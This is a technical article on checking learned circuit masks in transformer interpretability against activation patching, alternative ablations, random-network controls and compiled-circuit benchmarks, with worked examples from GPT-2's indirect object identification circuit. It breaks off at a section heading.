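# Checking learned circuit masks against activation patching and independent ablations

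## What a learned circuit mask is and what counts as an independent check

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Much of this work on language models looks for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts inside the model that carry out one task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, one experiment at a time. Later they began to find them by training. They attach a switch to every part of the model, freeze the model's weights, and use gradient descent to turn off as many switches as possible while the model still does the task. The resulting vector of switches is called a learned circuit mask, or learned mask.

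A low loss after mask training shows that the parts left on can do the task with the rest turned off. Finding out whether the full model does the task the same way requires evidence that was not used to train the mask.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 117-million-parameter model used in most circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

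Every one of these components reads the stream and adds its own output back to it. If $h_i$ is the stream before layer $i$ and $f_i$ is what the layer computes, then $y_i = f_i(h_i)$ and $h_{i+1} = h_i + y_i$. Nothing ever overwrites the stream, so the input of any layer is a plain sum of everything that came before:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding of the input. Each term in the sum is a separate line of communication, from $j$ to $i$. That gives a graph, with components as nodes and terms as edges, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also split each head into its query, key and value inputs (the first two settle which positions the head attends to, the third what it copies from them). On their count GPT-2 small has about 32,000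 edges.

A mask can switch off nodes or edges. Switching off a node removes a component's output everywhere, while switching off an edge removes that output from the input of only one downstream component. Edge masks can therefore distinguish two circuits that contain the same components but connect them differently, which is why Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, preferred them for comparing the circuits found by different search methods. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, instead masked nodes, covering blocks, heads and single neurons at once.

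### How gradient descent finds a mask

Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) presented in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, makes a good model case. The user supplies prompts in pairs: a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$, which differs from $x$ in some small way that changes the right answer. The procedure first runs the intact model on $\tilde{x}$ and stores every component's output, $\tilde{y}_j$. Then it runs the model on $x$, with a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 on each edge:

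$$y_i = f_i\Big(z_{0i}\,y_0 + (1-z_{0i})\,\tilde{y}_0 + \sum_{1 \le j < i} \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)\Big)$$

Component $i$ receives $j$'s output on the original prompt when $z_{ji}=1$, $j$'s output on the corrupted prompt when $z_{ji}=0$, and a blend of the two for values in between.

The goal is a set of zeros and ones, but a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. Bhaskar and colleagues get round this with the hard concrete distribution, a noisy stand-in for a switch. Each edge has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$. At every training step the procedure draws a random $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

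$$q = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\Big), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,q - 0.1)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $1/\beta$ fixed at $2/3$. The second formula stretches $q$ a little beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it, so that a good share of the draws can land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. Some arithmetic shows the effect. At $\log\alpha = 0$ only about 5% of draws are exact zeros or ones, and the edge is undecided. At $\log\alpha = 5$ about 98% of draws are exactly 1, and at $-5$ about 98% are exactly 0. Gradient descent on $\log\alpha$ can thus move an edge smoothly from "undecided" to "on" or "off".

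What the search minimises is the distance between the pruned model (the network with its discarded edges replaced) and the intact model, under a limit on size:

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|M|} \ge c$$

Here $M$ is the full set of edges, $C$ the kept ones, $c$ the required sparsity, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. In practice the size limit becomes a penalty, and the loss is

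$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ a target. The multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ go *up* their gradient while the mask goes down its own, which keeps the pressure on. In the GPT-2 runs $t$ rose from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, in some runs to a value above 1, which no mask can reach. A second set of switches, on whole nodes, multiplies the first. Bhaskar and colleagues added it because edge switches alone had trouble getting to high sparsity.

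The last step is to round each mask value to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the mask values, then look for the threshold at which the fraction of edges rounded to 1 equals that average. Their thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Haider and colleagues, who use the same distribution on nodes, keep a component if its switch is more likely than not to be above zero. The choice of rounding rule matters because researchers draw and interpret the rounded circuit, and training never scored that exact circuit.

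Other methods change the parts and keep the plan. DiscoGP, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, gives each edge a logit $l_e$ and uses Gumbel-sigmoid noise,

$$s_e = \sigma\Big(\frac{l_e - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\Big)$$

with $U_1$ and $U_2$ random and $\tau$ a temperature. The forward pass uses the rounded value and the backward pass the gradient of the smooth one. The size penalty is the average of $\sigma(l_e)$ over all edges. DiscoGP's loss has a further term, which *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) spells out: the complement, meaning the model run on the discarded parts alone, should do no better than a random guess. The procedure in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) has no noise at all. One parameter per node, held between −1 and 1, goes through a step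 function, and the loss is the task's cross-entropy plus a multiple of the number of nodes kept.

The first term of the loss can be a KL term, which pushes the pruned model to reproduce the intact model's outputs, including its mistakes, or a task term, which pushes it to give correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) stresses this difference because a circuit that answers correctly where the model errs has left out something that determined the model's choice. If the mask is trained only on the task, the pruned model can even outperform the intact model on that task, in which case it no longer describes the original.

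### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Discarding a component means replacing its output, usually in one of four ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation, uses the component's output on another prompt. Optimal ablation uses a constant fitted to minimise the loss, typically the KL divergence from the intact model. The training ablation is the one used in the mask search. For Edge Pruning on GPT-2, it was resampling from the corrupted partner prompt.

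The four methods remove different things. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) objects to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes whatever varies across the reference set, so its effect depends on which prompts are in the set. If every prompt contains a repeated name, the average will still carry the information that some name repeats. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing the argument that zeros and means both push the network into states it would never reach on real text. But resampling brings in information from another prompt, which may point to a wrong answer.

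All four cause what Geng and colleagues call context distortion. The kept components still compute as usual, but their inputs now contain replacement values, so their outputs shift. A pruned model can match the intact model because its kept parts work well with those particular replacements.

Activation patching makes the same kind of replacement, but to one component at a time in an otherwise intact model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs: a clean run with all activations stored, a corrupted run on a prompt without the relevant signal, and a patched run, which repeats one of these with a single component's activation taken from the other and everything downstream recomputed. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the component is needed. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests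 whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The two can disagree about the same head. If two heads perform the same function in parallel, noising either one changes little because the other still works, while denoising either one may restore the answer. If the answer depends on both heads' outputs together, noising either one may remove the answer, while denoising only one changes little.

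Path patching narrows the replacement to a route. To measure how a head $h$ affects some later component $r$ directly, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. They run it on a new prompt and store all activations.
2. They do the same on the original prompt.
3. They run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output except $h$, which takes its output from the new prompt, and they record what $r$ would now receive. MLP blocks on the way recompute.
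4. They run the original prompt a last time with only $r$'s input set to the recorded value, and measure the output.

Freezing the other heads cuts off every route that passes through them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to any set of paths. A hypothesis is a list of important paths. The test feeds the original input to those paths and a different input to all the others, then averages the change in output. This average is the hypothesis's unexplained effect. The proportion explained is one minus the ratio of the unexplained effect to the effect of swapping the input on every path.

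Faithfulness is the word for how closely the pruned model reproduces the intact one, and it has no single formula. Wang and colleagues take $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F$ is the average margin of the right answer over the wrong one. Geng and colleagues' main score is the negative KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues report, among other things, a normalised margin

$$\frac{\bar{m}_C - \bar{m}_\varnothing}{\bar{m}_M - \bar{m}_\varnothing}$$

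in which $\bar{m}_\varnothing$ is the average margin of an empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the averages agree. They can agree while the pruned model is too sure of itself on half the prompts and too unsure on the other half, so a good average is weaker evidence than agreement prompt by prompt. A faithfulness figure therefore means something only together with its metric, its ablation and its data set. For edge masks the evaluation code matters too. Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges the search selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps *all* outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge. The latter tests a larger circuit than the one the search returned.

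A circuit's components are sufficient if they reproduce the behaviour with everything else ablated, and necessary if ablating only them in the intact model destroys it. A low mask loss is evidence of sufficiency under one ablation, but it gives no information about necessity unless the loss has a term for the complement, as DiscoGP's does. A circuit can be sufficient but not necessary even when the search has made no mistake. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the right answer. A search that finds one of them will score as perfectly faithful, yet removing that circuit from the intact model changes nothing because the other still produces the right answer.

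### The standard test case: indirect object identification

Most of the evidence on masks comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model is given "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the indirect object minus its score for the subject. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and scores the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

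A person could solve the task in three steps: list the names so far, cross out the one that occurs twice, and say the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads for each step by path patching backwards from the output, first looking for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that feed into those, and so on. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The labels give the layer and head numbers, both counted from zero.

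| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are out |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
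| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", detect the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of the token after the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Supply the induction heads with what they match on |

The name movers are copying heads. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through one of them and converted the result to word scores, that name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. The four S-inhibition heads influence which name gets copied by changing where the name movers attend. They attend to the second "John" and alter the name movers' queries so that attention goes to "Mary". They pass on two signals, one about which name repeats and one about where it first appeared. By swapping each signal separately, Wang and colleagues found that position affects the logit difference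 more than identity does. The difference is roughly $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where $S_{\text{pos}}$ and $S_{\text{tok}}$ represent the position and identity signals, each set to 1 if correct and −1 if inverted.

Two of the classes make IOI a hard case for masks. The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads make the model less confident, which would help because confident mistakes are penalized heavily in training. The team found the backup name movers by accident, when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5% because heads that had done little before took over the copying. Wang and colleagues admit that their list of eight backup heads is somewhat arbitrary. It includes the heads outside the other classes whose effect after the knockout passed a 2% threshold, and they don't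 all behave alike.

Many studies judge masks by comparing them with this circuit, but it is a poor standard for correctness. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block in place, so the circuit doesn't show which MLPs matter, even though the model fails the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The circuit also failed the strictest of their own tests. Bhaskar and colleagues add that hand searches try one ablation at a time and may miss how components interact. When a mask disagrees with the 26 heads, either could be wrong.

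### Two readings of a low loss

Suppose a search returns a small mask with a low loss on IOI. The search may have *recovered* a mechanism, meaning that the intact model uses the kept components for this task, in roughly the roles they have in the pruned model. Or it may have *assembled* one from components that do other things in the intact model, or that do this job only when something else breaks. Together they produce the right output once the replacement values are in place.

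The second could easily happen with the backup name movers. A mask that discarded the three name movers and kept the backups might well reach a low loss, because the ablation would activate the backups. A reader would then conclude that GPT-2 small copies names with heads that contribute little in normal operation. The negative name movers could lead to a different error. Dropping them improves a pure task loss and makes the circuit smaller, so the search favors discarding them even though they affect the intact model's output. A KL loss removes most of this bias, which is a good reason to prefer it.

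Haider and colleagues raise a general concern that pruning might learn a new solution, as in the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, and miss the mechanism the model really has. That hypothesis holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains subnetworks that perform a task well, so choosing what to delete is a form of training. A mask over 32,000 edges has $2^{32{,}000}$ settings, and the loss depends only on the outputs they produce.

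Haider and colleagues address this through their choice of training ablation. They argue that zero and mean ablation leave room for such compensation, whereas a corrupted prompt supplies evidence for the wrong answer, so a circuit that survives it must contain components that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. This is a sound reason to train with resampling, but the kept components could carry the relevant information, and prevail over misleading replacements, without the intact model's answer depending on them. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness under resampling, too, is sometimes higher for the circuit that reproduces the model less well. Bhaskar and colleagues concede that a circuit found by their own method can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

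A mask can also fall between these two readings. It may keep one of several redundant mechanisms, as in the twin circuits example, or a real mechanism with some assembled parts where the size penalty removed too much. Two masks with different components may also represent the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues argue that structurally different circuits can implement the same computation, and that the search picks more or less arbitrarily among interchangeable edges.

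### What makes a check independent

A check can help decide between the readings if they predict different results for it and the mask search did not optimise the quantity that the check measures.

The most common check, faithfulness on held-out prompts, meets neither in full. Bhaskar and colleagues were right to introduce it, since earlier studies had scored circuits on the same examples they used to find them. On IOI they trained on 200 prompts and tested on 36,084. With 200 prompts and tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, a search could easily overfit to quirks of particular names or sentences, and a held-out test would expose that. But the new prompts come from the same templates, and the discarded components get the same kind of replacement value. An assembled circuit that copies the non-repeated name will copy it on the new prompts as well. We would expect a pass under both readings,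 so a pass rules out overfitting to examples but does not distinguish between the readings.

To separate them, the experimenter has to change something else about the set-up. One way is to change the intervention, either by replacing the discarded components with values the search never used, or by leaving the rest of the model intact and ablating or patching the kept components. If the mask recovered a mechanism, those components should still matter. If the mask depends on its replacement values, there is no reason to expect it to work with others. The experimenter can also test the mask on new data, provided the prompts differ in kind, such as prompts with other sentence patterns or vocabulary, or cases in which the model errs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caution that a behaviour exists only relative to a data set, and that an account accurate on one may fail on the next, so a failure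 here may mean only that the account is narrow. Finally, the experimenter can repeat the search from another random start or with another size target. Separate searches should keep finding the same components if only one set can do the job, but may find different ones if many sets can.

How independent a check is depends on how the mask search was set up. Masks trained from two seeds share the training ablation, the prompts and the loss, so they can agree on the same artefact. Their agreement shows that the optimiser is stable but is much weaker evidence about the objective. Mean and resample ablation supply different values, but both act on the same discarded components, so a mask that survives the change has not been tested inside the intact model. Removing the kept edges from the whole model is a new test for Edge Pruning, but DiscoGP's loss already includes a version of it, so a pass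 there is about as informative as a low training loss.

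## Controls with a known answer: random networks and built-in mechanisms

Experimenters can also run a mask search on a network for which they already know the right answer. A network with random weights has learned no mechanism, so any success comes from training the mask. If someone has built a mechanism into the network, experimenters can compare the kept components with it one by one. These controls test the search method rather than any particular mask on GPT-2.

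### Masks on untrained vision networks

The earliest of these controls come from image classification. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze the weights of small random networks and trained only a mask over them. Each weight had one trainable number $m$, and on each forward pass the weight kept its random value with probability $\sigma(m)$ and became zero otherwise. With learned masks, the networks correctly classified 95.3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 65.4% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy, and an unmasked random network does no better.

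Zhou and colleagues then multiplied the kept weights in each layer by the total number of weights in the layer divided by the number kept. They also replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign. The last column below gives the accuracy of the same networks after ordinary training of the weights.

| Network | Weights | Mask | Mask, rescaled | Mask, rescaled, signs only | Trained weights |
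|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 266,000 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 4.3 million | 64.4 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 2.4 million | 65.4 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 65.3 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

These are the best test accuracies over all pruning rates, so they slightly overstate the masks' performance. Still, the best mask is within about three points of the trained weights on every network and slightly better than them on MNIST. The signs-only results also rule out the possibility that the masks depended on a few weights that happened to have the right size.

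Zhou and colleagues argue that deleting weights works so well because masking is itself a kind of training. In a separate experiment, they trained a network, marked the smallest weights for pruning, and retrained the rest from their initial values. The retrained networks generally did better with the pruned weights frozen at zero than at their random initial values, probably because most of those weights had been moving towards zero during training and setting them to zero finished the move. To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero, and left it at its initial value otherwise. These networks did as well as those with every pruned weight at zero at low pruning rates, and better at high ones.

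Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and keeps the top $k\%$ in each layer. Gradient descent updates all the scores, including those of discarded weights, so a discarded weight can return to the subnetwork. In a random Wide ResNet-50, a standard image network, they found a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller standard network. The subnetwork has fewer weights than the ResNet-34.

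They also argue that such subnetworks should exist. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of performing well and there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that none performs well is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider and $S$ grows rapidly. This treats overlapping subnetworks as independent draws, so it gives an intuition rather than a proof. A network of random values can also perform well with no connections deleted. *Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection $K$ fixed random values, and training picks one of them. This reaches 97.0% on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

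These results grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis and are easy to confuse with it. Frankle and Carbin, who proposed the hypothesis, train a network, delete its smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and train those again. They claim that the remaining subnetwork *learns* well, so its final ability comes from the second round of training. The experiments above involve no weight training, so all of the ability comes from the selection. This corresponds to the strong form of the hypothesis, which is behind Haider and colleagues' worry that pruning might learn a new solution.

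These experiments show that mask training can reach a low loss even when there was nothing to find. They don't show that this happens with circuit masks, which switch whole attention heads or edges and have far fewer switches.

### Masks on random language models

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) is closer to the circuit setting. It tests what BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, learned about grammar during pretraining. The usual method is to train a small extra network, called a probe, on the model's activations. But a powerful probe can learn the task by itself, and a good score is then weak evidence of what BERT learned. Cao and colleagues replaced the probe with a mask, which can only delete weights and adds no new computation. They trained the mask with the hard concrete distribution, as in Edge Pruning, and set discarded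 weights to zero.

They ran the search on three versions of BERT: the pretrained model, one with random weights everywhere except in the word embeddings, and one with entirely random weights. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (working out which word depends on which) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations). Scores are percentages on each task's usual measure.

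| Task | Pretrained | Random except embeddings | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Named entity recognition | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

On parsing and named entities, the pretrained model scores far higher than the random one, so most of the score there depends on what BERT learned. On tagging, however, a random BERT that keeps only the pretrained embeddings comes within six points of the pretrained model. Cao and colleagues expected this for tasks that depend mainly on the word itself, since most words usually take the same tag whatever the context. We therefore can't learn much about BERT's layers from a mask score of 93% on tagging without comparing it with the random model's 87.5%.

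Even the fully random model tags 71.53% of words correctly, but we can't credit the mask with all of that. Cao and colleagues trained an output layer together with the mask, and a trained output layer can learn to recognise common words from random vectors. The comparison would be cleaner with a fourth condition, in which the output layer trains on a random BERT without a mask.

Cao and colleagues conclude that a mask is less able to learn a task on its own than a conventional probe, but their figures support this less consistently across tasks than the summary suggests. On fully random BERT, the mask scores far below the probe on named entities (30.83 against 53.25). The two are three points apart on parsing, and on tagging the mask does slightly better than the probe on the random models, contrary to their conclusion.

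As well as comparing accuracy, Cao and colleagues counted the weights kept in each layer. In the pretrained model, these were concentrated in particular layers, lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for named entities, the same order earlier probing studies had found. In the BERT with random layers, they were spread evenly. We should be suspicious of a mask whose kept components look positioned like those of a random model, even if its loss is good.

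The same control can be applied to any circuit mask by running the identical search on a copy of the model that has the same size but random weights. If the random copy reaches a similar loss, the loss on the original is no evidence of a learned mechanism. If it does much worse, the learned weights matter, but perhaps only because they supply good parts from which the search can assemble a circuit. This control can't detect assembly from parts such as heads that copy words or detect repetition, because a random network has none. Training a mask for a nonsense task on the pretrained model comes closer to detecting it.

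### How much a selection can encode

Counting gives a limit on what selection could do by itself. Suppose a search returns $k$ of $N$ components. The number of possible answers is $\binom{N}{k}$, so the choice among them can carry at most

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$$

bits of information from the training data into the pruned model. Everything else the pruned model "knows" was already in the frozen weights.

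The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. There are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads from 144, so the choice carries at most 95 bits. The limit is higher for an edge mask. One IOI circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found has a sparsity of 98.8%. On a count of 32,000 edges, that leaves about 384, and choosing them takes up to 3,000 bits. If the mask can be any size, the limit is one bit per switch.

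| Mask | Switches | Kept | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 26 | 95 bits |
| Edges of GPT-2 small | about 32,000 | 384 | 3,000 bits |
| Neurons of BERT | 55,296 | any number | 55,296 bits |
| Weights of the MNIST network | about 266,000 | any number | 266,000 bits |

The bottom row helps to explain the results on random networks. Zhou and colleagues trained on 55,000 MNIST images, and writing down which of ten digits each one shows takes about 183,000 bits. Their mask had room for the complete list of labels, and more. (It can't have been only a list, or it would have failed on the test images.)

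Suppose every pruned model simply guesses between the two names in IOI. The chance that one such model is right on all 200 of Bhaskar and colleagues' training prompts is $2^{-200}$. The chance that at least one of $S$ models is right on all 200 is at most $S$ times as large, whether or not the models are independent. With $2^{95}$ head masks, that is at most $2^{-105}$, so this kind of luck can't explain a perfect score. With $2^{3000}$ edge masks, the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't rule out a lucky fit. One of those masks could fit the 200 prompts by accident, and testing on held-out prompts would expose this overfitting.

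The limit applies only to the switches. Optimal ablation replaces the outputs of discarded components with trained constants, which can also carry information. A trained output layer, like the one Cao and colleagues used, can too.

A small number of bits doesn't show that the mask found a real mechanism. Naming 26 heads takes the same 95 bits whether the model really uses those heads or they just happen to work well together. Assembling a new mechanism also takes few bits if the parts are good. The output of a pruned model made of pretrained heads is far from random because some of the heads already copy names, and a few well-chosen deletions might be enough to make them copy the right name.

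Cao and colleagues varied the number of switches from one for every weight down to one for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices. Even the 72-bit mask had high accuracy on tagging and parsing, while conventional probes lost much of their accuracy when limited to around 20,000 bits. Seventy-two bits are too few to encode the rules of English grammar, so the knowledge must have been in the frozen weights or in the output layer, which the 72 bits don't include. But the bit count can't establish whether the intact BERT uses those matrices in the same way.

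### Networks with a built-in mechanism

The opposite control is a network with a built-in mechanism. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on two such transformers. The two-layer one outputs, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are x, and the three-layer one reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits edge for edge.

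That is a success, since a search that can't find the only circuit in a model would be useless. But it took some care. Bhaskar and colleagues used zero ablation on the compiled models and resampling from corrupted prompts on GPT-2, so the control tests a slightly different method from the one they used for their main results. They also chose separate settings for each program. The first took 720 training steps. For list reversal, they found the size penalty "tricky" to set because it was easy to prune too little or too much, and they ended up with 6,000 steps and a much lower learning rate for the mask. On a compiled program, anyone can detect a badly set penalty by comparing the result with the correct circuit, but on GPT-2 the search still returns a circuit and nothing in it reveals the error.

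Compiled weights also differ greatly from trained weights. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows the gap with 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known circuits. The technique, strict interchange intervention training, swaps activations between inputs. It penalises the network if swapping a component's activation has a different effect from swapping the matching variable in the program, or if components outside the intended circuit affect the output.

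Masks did less well on this benchmark, which used Subnetwork Probing, Cao and colleagues' procedure, adapted to circuits in one version for nodes and one for edges. Both versions were substantially worse at identifying the true circuits than ACDC. ACDC is Conmy and colleagues' greedy search, which tests edges one at a time and removes those whose ablation makes little difference. It was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge instead of measuring it.

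A newer mask method did better in a later test. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) followed the InterpBench recipe to train a transformer with six layers of four heads on a simplified IOI circuit. Every method gives each edge a score, and they measured how well the scores separate true edges from the rest using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

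The mask method, uniform gradient sampling, trains one probability per edge on a KL loss plus a size penalty, with resampled replacements, and uses that probability as the edge's score. It reached 0.74, meaning it ranked a true edge above a false one about three times out of four. This is well above chance but some way short of the perfect recovery on Tracr. The best attribution method reached 0.81, and several others scored between 0.71 and 0.78. The small differences between methods deserve little weight, because there is only one model and the random control scored 0.44 when it should average 0.5.

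Exact edge patching, which ablates each edge separately and measures the effect, scored 0.28 in the comparison, so its ranking mostly placed false edges above true ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, or that single ablations poorly predict the effect of ablating many edges at once. Either could make a ranking bad, but neither obviously explains why it would be worse than random. This result is a reason not to assume that patching is right whenever it disagrees with a mask.

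### Several perfect circuits in one network

In all these tests, one circuit counts as correct, but a network produced by ordinary training may have no single correct circuit. Very small networks allow a complete check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and give an output of 0 or 1. They tried every candidate explanation, so an incomplete search can't explain their results. They found that several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that matched it under interventions. Several algorithms matched, and one algorithm could match in several places.

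A made-up example shows how easily this happens. A network is to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = a \text{ or } b, \quad h_2 = a \text{ and } b, \quad h_3 = a \text{ and not } b, \quad h_4 = b \text{ and not } a$$

The network outputs 1 when $h_1 - h_2 + h_3 + h_4 - 0.5$ is positive. There are 16 ways to keep or zero the four neurons, and six of these compute XOR correctly on all four inputs. The two smallest, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$, share no neurons, and the intact network uses both. The first pair computes XOR as "at least one but not both", and the second as "only $a$ or only $b$". Their outputs before the threshold are identical, 0.5 when the answer is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. Neither a loss on outputs nor a size penalty can distinguish them, so which pair a mask search returns would depend on the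 random start.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a LessWrong post, tries to break such ties with more tests, using a perceptron trained on XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It treats a candidate circuit as one piece and the rest of the network as its environment, and patches activations between a clean and a corrupted run. Testing sufficiency then means denoising the whole circuit at once, and testing necessity means noising it. Two further tests patch the environment instead. A circuit is complete if making only the environment's activations clean fails to restore the answer, and independent if corrupting only those activations preserves the answer.

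Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency, and several on necessity. Completeness and independence separated them, and the same set of neurons scored highest on both. But circuits with those neurons can include different connections, and all the leading variants scored the same, including some where neither contains the other.

Tests on the environment (the neurons outside the circuit) helped where tests on the circuit didn't, which is encouraging. A mask search works on the circuit's output, so in the four-neuron example, where each pair is sufficient, it can find one pair and miss the other, which only shows up when the remaining neurons are tested. Still, the set of neurons that did best in the tests isn't confirmed as the true circuit, because the experimenters know that the network computes XOR but nobody built in how it does so.

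### From small models to pretrained ones

Of these results, perfect recovery on Tracr carries over least to GPT-2 and larger models. A compiled model contains little besides its program, so a search has no spare components from which to build a substitute circuit. GPT-2 small has backup name movers and many heads that serve other tasks. The Tracr result therefore shows only that gradient descent can find a sparse circuit when there is just one to find. The compiled models are also much smaller. The larger of the two has three layers, while Bhaskar and colleagues also apply Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code with 3.88 million edges.

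Failures on models with known circuits should carry over to other models better than successes do. *InterpBench*'s models are very small and have one circuit each, and the paper argues that a method that can't find the circuit there won't give faithful results in the largest language models. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. Exact edge patching did worse than random on Mueller and colleagues' small IOI model, yet on GPT-2's IOI task its circuits were the most faithful in their benchmark when averaged over circuit sizes. The two results don't contradict each other, because faithfulness isn't the same as recovering the true circuit, but they show that a poor score on a small built-in circuit can't predict how faithful a method's circuits will be elsewhere. If masks score poorly, it therefore makes more sense to check them on the pretrained model than to discard them.

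The ties in Boolean networks may arise partly because the networks' task is so simple. There are only 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so even a subcircuit that computed one of them at random would match XOR one time in 16. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary on every prompt, and a subcircuit is much less likely to match all of those by chance. But the model also has vastly more subcircuits, too many to settle the question by enumeration as Méloux and colleagues did. At a million masks per second, trying every set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small would take about $10^{15}$ years.

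## Changing the ablation the mask was trained with

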